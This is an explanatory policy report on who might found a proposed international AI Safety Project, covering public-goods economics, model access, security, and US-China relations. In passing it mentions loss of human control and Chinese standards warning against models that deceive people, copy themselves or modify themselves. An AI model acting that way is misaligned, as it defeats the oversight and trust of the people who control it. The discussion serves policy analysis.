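# The roles of the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society in starting an international AI safety project

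## The proposed safety project and the actors expected to start it

The AI Safety Project is a proposed international institution for technical research on making advanced AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. It would have large computing resources, its own engineers and scientists, and access to companies' most capable models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed it in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) and expected the US and UK governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start it, with a broad membership to follow. It does not exist yet. Governments and researchers disagree about whether these are the right founders, whether China or the United Nations should join at the start, and whether the world needs a shared laboratory at all.

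### Four institutions, one of them for research

Eleven people wrote the proposal. Three of them, including the lead author Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto also did contract work for OpenAI. The others came from universities and research centres, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Robert Trager at Oxford. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the Project would depend on such companies for the models it studied. Some of the people who named the labs as likely founders were therefore lab employees. This is relevant to judging the proposal but is no reason to dismiss it, since they presumably had a good sense of what their employers would hand over.

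The authors began with a list of jobs that somebody might need to do internationally, then grouped the jobs into four bodies.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Existing bodies it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts to a shared scientific view of opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, possibly check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency |
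| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research | CERN, ITER |

The Safety Project would only do research, while the Governance Organization would make and enforce rules. The Safety Project would not write regulations, inspect data centres or control anyone's supply of chips.

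Ho and colleagues made modest claims about what research alone could achieve. In a table matching each job to the goals it might serve, they marked standards "yes" and safety research "maybe" for the safe development and use of AI. They marked safety research "no" for managing geopolitical risk. The table, from mid-2023, also lists existing international efforts for each job, but none for safety research. They did mention two possible beginnings, a British taskforce on foundation models and a proposed US multilateral research institute, both still in an exploratory phase.

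### How the Project would work

The design borrows from two very large scientific collaborations, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that a group of governments is building in France. In Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024), an essay collection from the think tank Chatham House, Elliot Jones describes CERN's main function as providing equipment too expensive for any one country. For AI safety, the equivalent would be data centres and engineers who can run large experiments in them.

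The analogy with CERN is weaker here because CERN's members built their own accelerators, whereas the models that safety researchers most need to study belong to private companies, which guard them as trade secrets. The Project would therefore have to negotiate for model access, meaning permission for outsiders to test or study a company's model. Access ranges from sending the model queries to inspecting its weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Jones adds that researchers would need the training data and other material on how each model was designed.

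The Project's staff would study how reliable models are and what dangerous things they can do. They would also develop training methods that make bad behaviour rarer, and safeguards for models already in use, such as monitoring and accident response. Ho and colleagues hoped that the Project's standing and equipment would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety, and that bringing them together would help findings spread faster. They thought the Project need not be a collaboration between governments, as CERN and ITER are, and that its organisers should make room for the expertise in companies and civil society.

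The economic argument for sharing the cost is that safety research is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it and so tends to attract too little money. A company that pays for a better test for dangerous model behaviour and publishes it helps its competitors as much as itself, so each company has some reason to wait for the others. A common institution avoids this problem by collecting contributions from all its members. Jones's examples of what private firms might undersupply include robustness benchmarks and auditing tools.

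People often call this sort of plan a "CERN for AI", a phrase that causes some confusion. The GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces the phrase to a 2017 speech by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. It notes that the phrase can mean a joint effort to train frontier models, to build socially useful applications, or to do fundamental and safety research. The AI Safety Project is an effort of the third kind.

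### The claim about who goes first

The proposal has only two sentences on who would found the Project and who should belong to it. They contain three separate ideas, and a reader can accept one without the others.

One observation is that "perceptions of AI risk vary around the world". Some governments treat severe harm from advanced AI as a serious possibility, while others see it as a remote worry or a distraction from economic development.

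Ho and colleagues wrote that, because perceptions of the risk differ, such an effort "would likely be" led by "frontier risk-conscious actors", meaning those that take the danger seriously and act on it. Their examples are the US and UK governments, AGI (artificial general intelligence) labs and civil society groups. This is a forecast, not a recommendation, and the only evidence they offered for it is the difference in perceptions. One can agree that countries see the risk differently and still doubt that the most worried ones will pay for a laboratory.

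The remaining advice is that membership should be broad in the long run, so that people around the world recognise the research and use it when they build and deploy AI. A safety method that Chinese or Indian developers regard as an Anglo-American product may do little for the safety of Chinese or Indian models, however good it is. One suggested incentive to join is to publish the safety findings for everyone, while members jointly own other, commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. That would make the Project partly a club, a joint effort in which a limited group of members share costs and receive benefits that outsiders do not.

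The proposal does not explain how a small founding group would grow into a broad membership, and it gives no timetable or terms of entry. In its discussion of the Governance Organization, the paper observes that aligned countries may form clubs because clubs make decisions more easily, and that this "may make it harder to enlist other countries later in the process". It does not apply this warning to the Safety Project. The risk still exists there, but it is probably smaller because joining a laboratory commits a country to much less than accepting a set of rules.

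### The difficulties the authors listed

Model access is the first obstacle on their list that directly affects membership. Outsiders with access might copy a model's weights, use its answers to build an imitation, or learn enough about its construction to rebuild it. The lab would lose its most valuable asset, and a dangerous technology might spread. Ho and colleagues suggested tighter information security and limits on who may join, but such limits conflict with the broad membership they wanted in the end. They thought the problem was smaller for some kinds of work. Researchers can design many tests just by querying a model, and those who study a model's internal workings need the weights but may not need the newest model.

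The authors also worried that the Project would draw safety researchers out of the labs, where they may do their best work because they are close to the systems, though joint appointments might help. They concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether a Safety Project is the most effective route to better safety techniques. Ho's (2023) summary for Google DeepMind, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, left open which parts of safety research suit collaboration and which suit single companies.

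Brundage, one of the co-authors, later gave the wider idea of a "CERN for AI" a low "policy readiness level" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He said the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

### What each founder could bring

Ho and colleagues did not assign contributions to the founders, but a rough division is easy enough to see.

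The US government has the most money of the four and legal authority over the largest group of frontier labs. It also has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Britain has far less money, and its main asset is skill in testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines advanced models for the government. The labs have the models and many of the people who understand them best.

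A recent British project gives some idea of how such a bargain might look. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) put the lab's backing at up to £300 million, of which the state is paying £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million, but *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that their share consists of credits and model access rather than cash. As much as two thirds of the total is therefore something only the companies can supply, presumably valued at prices they set. The lab is national and addresses one kind of danger, so it is weak evidence about an international project, but it does suggest that governments should expect to provide most of the cash.

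Civil society here means charities, campaign groups, universities and philanthropic funders. Their contribution is harder to quantify. Because they do not answer to ministers or shareholders, their involvement can help the public trust the Project's findings about products that some of its founders sell. They can also keep up public pressure when a government loses interest.

### Research, networks, standards and treaties

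The argument over who must be present at the start depends largely on what kind of joint effort people have in mind. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. Joint research is one model, separate from those for building consensus, coordinating policy and enforcing restrictions.

In a research project, members pool money, machines and staff to produce findings. A network of institutes requires less from its members. The national bodies compare methods but keep their own budgets and priorities. The existing network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Standards are written descriptions of good practice, which developers may follow voluntarily or because a law requires it. A treaty binds the states that join it, and they usually want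 a way to check that the others comply.

The absence of a major country would do much more damage to a treaty on frontier AI than to a research laboratory. If either the United States or China refused to sign, the treaty would not cover many of the most capable models. A laboratory could do useful work with a handful of members, provided one of them supplied the models. It is therefore easier to justify starting with few members for research than for rules, and an argument that a treaty must include China does not necessarily apply to a laboratory.

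Recent diplomacy has mostly concerned rules. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, Britain, China, France, Japan and India did not sign.

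### What exists, and the five views

In June 2024 Jones wrote that no single global institution existed for promoting or researching safer AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still listed the four bodies among international proposals at a conceptual or early negotiating stage. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of an institution on the proposed model and scale.

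The closest existing equivalent is the Alignment Project, a global fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI reports £27 million in support and a first round of 60 grants. The fund's backers look much like the founders Ho and colleagues had in mind. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists British and Canadian public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* adds Microsoft and OpenAI, with £5.6 million coming from OpenAI. Neither list names a US government body. The Alignment Project also gives grants of up to £1 million to researchers elsewhere, rather than running a laboratory with a common staff.

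Another candidate, the European Future AI Initiative, is structured like the proposed project, but its aim is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Seven European states and the European Commission announced it on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. Some designs would need much more money. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, a plan for a European institution devoted to trustworthy AI, proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, roughly a thousand times what the Alignment Project has raised. Ho and colleagues set out an ambition of "significant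 compute" but gave no budget.

Five views now compete over what should happen next:

- A small group of risk-conscious actors should start the Project and admit others later, the sequence that Ho and colleagues expected.
- The United States and China should both take part from the beginning. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, holds that Britain needs both of them on board to secure global guardrails, which is a claim about rules that others extend to research.
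- Britain and other middle powers, states with real diplomatic or technical weight that are neither of the two giants, should convene the effort. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported.
- The United Nations should host it, with membership open to every country from the first day.
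- Nobody should build a shared project now. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case on the ground that AI safety is short of enforcement and political will more than of research, and asks for a treaty with red lines first and an inspection body after it.

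## The case for a small group of concerned actors going first

Ho and colleagues forecast that risk-conscious actors would lead, but they did not explain why the actors most worried about AI would be the ones to pay for a safety project. A well-known economic theory explains why, which makes their forecast look much stronger.

### Why the most worried would pay first

Because safety research is a public good, governments have the same reason as companies to wait for somebody else to fund it. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained how groups sometimes overcome this problem. A member who acts alone bears the whole cost of a shared good but receives only part of the benefit, so it will pay only if that part exceeds the cost. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay alone. In an "intermediate" group no member would, but the group is small enough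 for each to notice whether the others are contributing. Such a group may get the good, but only with some agreement about sharing the cost. In a very large group no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and Olson expected members to pay nothing unless someone compelled them or offered them a separate reward for contributing.

Olson also thought that unequal groups are more likely than equal ones to provide a shared good. One or two members who care a great deal may find the good worth providing even though the rest will benefit without contributing, whereas if everyone cares moderately, perhaps nobody cares enough to act.

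Olson wrote mainly about individuals and firms, but he and Zeckhauser applied the reasoning to states in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They concluded that alliances supply too little of whatever their members want in common, and that the members who value it most contribute more than their share.

How much a state values safety research depends on what it stands to lose, how likely it thinks the harm is, and how far the research would reduce the danger. If two governments have the same amount to lose, but one puts the chance of disaster at one in five and the other at one in two hundred, the first will value the same laboratory forty times as much. The more worried government therefore pays first, even if it is no more public-spirited than the other.

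### An illustration with six states

In a made-up example, six states, A to F, would each lose 100 units of value if advanced AI went badly wrong. A research project costing 2.5 units would cut the risk by a tenth. Each state's expected loss is its own estimate of the risk multiplied by 100, and its benefit from the project is a tenth of that loss.

| State | Its estimate of the risk | Expected loss | Benefit if the project cuts the risk by 10 per cent | Benefit if the cut is 15 per cent |
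|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 5% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| D | 2% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| F | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| All six | | 38.5 | 3.85 | 5.775 |

The project is worth building for the group as a whole, since it costs 2.5 and the six states' benefits total 3.85. No state will build it alone, because even A would get a benefit of only 2. The six are therefore an intermediate group in Olson's sense. But A and B's benefits total 3, so the two of them can start the project without waiting for the other four and still come out 0.5 ahead.

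A and B cannot split the cost equally, because half of 2.5 is 1.25, which is more than the project is worth to B. A, the most worried state, has to pay at least 1.5, or 60 per cent of the cost, and will not pay more than 2. That leaves B paying between 0.5 and 1.

The arrangement also depends heavily on A. Without B, states A, C and D could still cover the cost, with a combined benefit of 2.7, but without A, the other five would gain only 1.85 between them and the project would not start. If A stayed but lowered its estimate of the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, the combined benefit to all six states would be only 2.35, and the project would not seem worth the money.

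Two founders would probably build too small a project as well. A and B receive about 78 per cent of the total benefit. They would turn down an extension that cost 1 and gave the six states 1.2 in benefits, because only about 0.94 of that would go to them.

Now suppose the other states start using the results, and worldwide use cuts the risk by 15 per cent instead of 10. The founders' benefit rises from 3 to 4.5, so they could spend up to 1.5 on bringing others in, for example by subsidising computing time or training engineers, without ending up worse off than they were on their own. C, D, E and F would also gain a total of 0.425 by their own estimates. Even if adopting the safety methods cost those four states 1.9 between them, a deal could still leave all six better off. The most attractive feature of starting small is that the founders have a selfish reason to want the results to spread.

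These are the benefits as the states see them, so the reasoning helps predict which states will pay, but not which are right about the danger. If the true risk were 1 per cent everywhere, A and B would be spending 2.5 on something worth 0.2 to them combined. If it were 20 per cent everywhere, F would be getting a benefit of 2 while believing it was getting 0.05.

The same reasoning applies to companies and charities, with some changes. A charity that shared A's estimate of the risk and cared equally about all six states would count 600 units at stake rather than 100, and would value the project at 12. It would be willing to pay the whole cost if it had the money, which may be why civil society groups are often early advocates but rarely the main funders. A frontier lab is more likely to respond to the separate rewards Olson had in mind. It might share its models in return for early access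 to the findings, or for a say in tests that regulators could later adopt.

### Lighthouses and whaling quotas

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied situations in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. He used the letter k for the smallest number of people who can gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. They may resent the free riders, who gain more, but despite their restraint or expense they are better off than if nobody had cooperated.

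Schelling assumed for simplicity that everyone is identical, so that only the number of cooperators matters. When states are unequal, it also matters which ones cooperate. In the example, A and B are enough, while B, C, D, E and F are not.

Such a group is harder to assemble if outsiders can undo its work. Shipowners who want to build a lighthouse need only enough members to keep each one's share of the cost small, and it doesn't matter how many other ships use the light. A limit on catching whales also depends on what outsiders do. If enough of them keep hunting freely, the whales will disappear and the limit won't be worthwhile, however many whalers observe it.

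A few countries can fund a laboratory that publishes safety research, and others can benefit from its results. An agreement to hold back the development of dangerous models depends much more on wide participation, and some plans for a joint laboratory include such an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of these plans. In one, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would be the only body allowed to train models using more than 10²³ computing operations. In another, a Multinational AGI Consortium would have a similar monopoly above 10²⁴. If only two or three countries adopted such a rule, they would restrict their own companies while companies elsewhere carried on. The economic case for a small research project therefore does not justify a shared monopoly.

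Even for a research project, the lighthouse comparison is slightly too optimistic. A captain has every reason to look at the light, but a developer may reject a safety method as slow, expensive or bad for the product, and may then cause an accident that also harms people in the founding countries. A and B need the project to cut the risk by at least 8.3 per cent to recover their 2.5. If use within their own borders cut it by only 5 per cent, because most of the danger came from careless developers elsewhere, their joint benefit would be 1.5 and they would not start. A small group can go first only if the research does a fair amount of good before the rest of the world adopts it.

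### Practical advantages of starting small

Speed is the most obvious reason to start with a small group. Olson noted that the costs of communicating, bargaining and running an organisation rise with the number of members, and that a group must meet some of those costs before it produces anything. A laboratory needs a site, a budget, a director and rules about who owns its discoveries, and governments can hold out for concessions on each. In a separate proposal for a standard-setting organisation, Ho and colleagues suggested that urgent risks might at first need "smaller groups of frontier AI states, or aligned states with relevant expertise". The same reasoning applies, probably more strongly, to research whose subject changes every few months, because nobody has to consent to a research finding before it becomes useful.

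It also helps that the AI industry is concentrated in a few companies and countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international governance of the most advanced models could focus on five to ten very large companies. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips had only one to three firms, whereas sensitive nuclear goods each had between six and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia, which designs the chips, is American; TSMC, which makes them, is Taiwanese; and ASML, which builds essential chipmaking machines, is Dutch. A few friendly governments could therefore bring together most of the equipment and many of the models that a safety laboratory would need, though not all of them, since Belfield also mentioned the large Chinese companies.

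A small group would also find it easier to protect its models, because each extra member adds staff, buildings and networks through which a model could leak. As an illustration, if each member had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 per cent with two members and 33 per cent with twenty. Countries that already exchange military intelligence have procedures for vetting staff and handling secrets, whereas a wider group would have to negotiate them from scratch.

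Keeping the group small would not guarantee security. Belfield recalled the case of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. Fuchs was a German refugee with British citizenship, so he came from the project's closest ally. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Government spies would be harder to keep out. A safety project might reduce the danger if it gave labs a reason to improve their security, or increase it by adding another place to steal from.

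### A more ambitious relative

Belfield later proposed a much larger venture with a similar founding group. It would be a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. Possible members include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries. Unlike the AI Safety Project, the partnership would train frontier models itself. It would test them carefully and might set an example of good practice, but safety research would not be its main product.

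The partnership could keep a powerful model for its members, whereas a published safety method benefits everyone. Belfield expected training runs to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computing clusters to cost roughly ten times as much. Allies would join to share those costs and get access to the results. Belfield thought they also had some leverage. If the United States shut them out, they could try to combine European and Asian chip firms, British and Canadian researchers and cheap Scandinavian power in a rival project. He considered that a poor second best, partly because the Asian allies depend on American military protection.

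The model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies pay for different tiers of access. Belfield admitted that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The United States would make the final decisions. The allies would have the right to complain or leave, but probably no vote, because Belfield worried that equal votes would produce deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States.

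The partnership would grow in stages. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger one. If things went well, chipmakers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, which would draw in the remaining private developers. More companies would join, but the number of countries might barely change. China would stay out permanently, since Belfield judged a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". The partnership would instead reassure rivals through measures such as edited risk assessments and perhaps inspections.

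Belfield ranked the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The feasibility ranking seems right, but a research-only project should do better because it needs far less money, does not ask companies to hand over their main business, and gives its members no new weapon to fight over. However, a partnership that builds frontier AI would give its members something valuable that outsiders lack, and a research-only project cannot offer that incentive to join.

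### What the argument takes for granted

This reasoning assumes that a government which perceives more risk will spend more on reducing it. Evidence from military alliances is mixed. Olson and Zeckhauser listed 14 NATO members by the size of their economies in 1964, with the share of national income that each spent on defence. The United States had by far the largest economy and spent 9.0 per cent, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7 per cent. The pattern among the other members is loose. Portugal is the clearest exception, with the second smallest economy and the second highest share, at 7.7 per cent. The rank correlation between size and share is about 0.49, or about 0.73 without Portugal, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

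The members with the most at stake did tend to pay disproportionately, but they were not the ones in the most danger. The European allies were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone. As Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out, one might have expected them to sacrifice more, but they generally sacrificed less. Size seems to have mattered more than exposure. If AI is similar, a large economy with mild concerns could be a better source of money than a small one with grave concerns. A state with 1,000 units to lose and a risk estimate of 1 per cent gets the same benefit from the project as B does.

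Scholars have also disputed the claim that America's NATO allies were free riders. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) reviewed the evidence against it and concluded that its meaning remained "very much in doubt". Defence budgets are an imperfect measure of what each ally gave to the others, because they pay for many things besides the common defence.

Olson and Zeckhauser expected free riding to fade when countries feel so threatened that they keep spending regardless of how much their allies spend. Britain, for example, maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more protection. A serious AI accident might make countries feel similarly threatened, but a laboratory that opened only afterwards would have missed its best chance to be useful.

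Governments worried about AI can also respond in ways other than funding a joint laboratory. They might regulate their own companies, enlarge their national testing institutes, or decide that the safest course is to own the most powerful AI before anyone else does. The argument works only if the founders both think the risk is high and believe that shared research is a good way to reduce it. The second belief is much less common than general concern about AI.

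The founding members also have to trust one another. A state will not commit money if it suspects that a partner whose funding the project needs may leave after an election. By Belfield's account, Britain and Canada, the junior partners in the Manhattan Project, mainly contributed research and some scientists, had no part in the decisions, and could not get access to the bomb after the war. If Britain supplied its best testers to an American-led laboratory, it would be wise to agree in advance who may use the results and what happens if a member leaves. Trust is even harder for companies, because they would be opening their most valuable products to researchers partly paid by their competitors.

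Finally, the founders need to roughly agree on what safety means. Scholefield and colleagues limited their review to misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to malfunctions, which range from unreliability and bias to a loss of human control. They left out harm to jobs, the environment and global equality, which some governments may well see as the main dangers. Even two governments that accept the narrower list could want different research. If A feared a loss of control and B feared terrorists, and only half of the project's work was relevant to terrorism, B's benefit would fall from 1 to 0.5. Together the two states would then gain 2.5, exactly what the project cost, so they would have no reason to start it.

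Better measurement would settle only some of these disagreements. Scholefield and colleagues found that nobody yet knew how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models. They also noted that test results can be hard to interpret, because a model that can answer difficult questions about biology cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. Two founders could get the same score on the same test and disagree about whether to be alarmed, so a group of "risk-conscious" states may be less united than the label suggests. This is not a reason to reject the project, since a joint laboratory might be the best place to work on measurement.

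### Bringing others in later

Ho and colleagues warn that rule-setting clubs may find it harder to enlist other countries later, and this partly applies to a laboratory too. By the time C arrives, A and B will have chosen the director, the site and the research agenda. C may see little point in paying for an institution that it cannot shape and whose published findings it already gets for free.

Schelling argued that a first coalition has to be large enough to benefit its own members, but can also be "too large", achieving so much that the remaining parties have no incentive to form or join one. The founding states could threaten to stop work unless the others contributed, but the threat would not be very convincing because the founders would already be better off with the project than without it.

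The best reply is that the founders mostly need other countries to use the research, which doesn't require membership. A developer in a country that never joins can still run a published test or copy a training method. If countries stay away because they distrust the founders, the founders can spend part of their gain, up to 1.5 in the example, on winning them over. They could offer seats on the scientific board, places for visiting researchers, or cheap licences for the commercially useful inventions that Ho and colleagues thought members might share. Contributing can also get easier as a group grows. In Schelling's lighthouse case, each new member lowers the next one's share of the cost, whereas staying outside a whaling limit becomes more tempting as more whalers accept it.

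A narrow project should be judged against what would happen without it. One that struggles to expand is clearly worse than a broad project that opens on the same day, but it is better than ten years of negotiation and no laboratory, because it produces useful research even if it never gains a third member.

This reply assumes that the founders will still want other members once they are established, but the security argument gives them a lasting excuse to keep others out. If the models are too sensitive to show to twenty countries in the first year, the more capable models of the fifth year are unlikely to be less sensitive. The founders could partly solve this by separating membership from access to the models' weights. New members could then help choose research topics, send staff and run tests through queries without handling the weights. The founders would do well to write those terms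 into the founding agreement, while A still needs B and neither is used to running the project alone.

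## The case for including both the United States and China from the start

People who think China should help write the project's terms would not be satisfied with good terms for joining later. In their view, a safety project that left out either the United States or China might do excellent research and still fail, because the developers who most needed the results had no part in it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that hopes for any global approach to AI safety depended on the two countries working together, and that each saw the other as the problem.

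### Why China's absence would matter

Chinese labs publish the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. A developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them or make users keep the safeguards. The best time to make such a model safer is therefore before release, when only the lab that trained it can do so. If the Project developed a training method that made dangerous behaviour rarer but Chinese labs did not use it, people everywhere could still download models trained without it.

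Outsiders could also use published findings, so the case for early membership depends on the assumption that people adopt methods more readily when they have helped to develop them. This assumption is plausible, though unproven. Engineers who have worked on a test know what it can and cannot detect, and a Chinese regulator would probably find it easier to require a test that Chinese scientists had helped to design than one from London.

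A project founded by the United States and its friends might also look like a way of holding China back. Washington already limits the chips that China can buy, and in mid-November 2026 it moved to restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Just Security, a legal and policy forum, describes China's View of itself as a champion of multilateralism as a response to such export controls. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expected even tighter controls and thought these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that in June the G7 countries discussed "trusted partner" access to American models while China's top diplomat called for a global cooperation body. If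 a safety laboratory had much the same members as the G7, Chinese officials could easily see it as another export control.

Leaving out the United States would be at least as damaging. The Project would probably lose access to many of the most capable closed models, and American labs would have less reason to use its findings.

### What Chinese experts and officials have said

A joint project would make little sense if nobody influential in China took severe risks seriously. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked for evidence of such concern by collecting public statements from both countries. They started by searching for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to find related terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized statements by government officials and by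 senior academics who advise them. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the statements that had no English version.

Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that if AI ever underwent an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in its abilities, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. The committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

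The committee's warning probably carries the most weight, because it appears in official security requirements. However, the same requirements list content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. Companies must also suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row, or five times in a day. Chinese officials and Western researchers could therefore agree to work on AI safety but want quite different research.

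Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were likely to find some. Their collection shows that prominent Chinese scientists hold such views, but not how common the views are or how much they affect policy. Wasil and Durgin described the scholars worried about existential risk as an influential minority, called their own method subjective, and noted that public statements reveal nothing about private discussions.

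Later developments suggest that the concern has lasted. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. In 2024 China had announced no plans for an official safety institute, but in 2025 several Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in international discussions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control.

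Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted any system that crossed certain "red lines" to be shut down immediately. Signatories of the dialogues' statements include Zhang and the computer scientist Andrew Yao from China, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio from North America.

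Other unofficial channels have also lasted. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a semi-official meeting in Beijing in August that brought Chinese agencies and think tanks together with American participants, including the Asia Society. Because these meetings cost little and commit nobody to anything, they are better evidence that a joint project could find willing scientists than that either government would fund it.

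### China's own plans for cooperation

China also has its own institutional plans. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wasil and Durgin quote, supports discussions at the United Nations about an international body to govern AI. It also calls for open-source sharing and for every country to benefit. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, as Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reported. Its English name is the World AI Cooperation Organization.

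A year later, at the Shanghai AI conference of July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times. The leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended. ChinaTechNews.com's *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) describes China as filling a gap that the United States had left by losing interest in alliances. Brookings' briefing for participants in a policy dialogue that month was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

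As China invests in its own partnerships, it will have less need to join other countries' institutions, which is a reason to invite it to the AI Safety Project early. But Chinese policy treats access to the technology as a central part of cooperation, while American policy treats it as a privilege for friendly countries. In return for joining, China might therefore ask for access that the United States has refused to give for years.

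### What the official talks of 2026 produced

The US and Chinese governments held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then did not hold another for over two years. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to begin a new dialogue between their governments. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls the decision significant and the long silence before it remarkable.

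The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats. At the Washington summit later that month, the governments agreed to make the dialogue ongoing, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

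In a speech in New York on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the closest the plans came to the work of a safety laboratory. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech and noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

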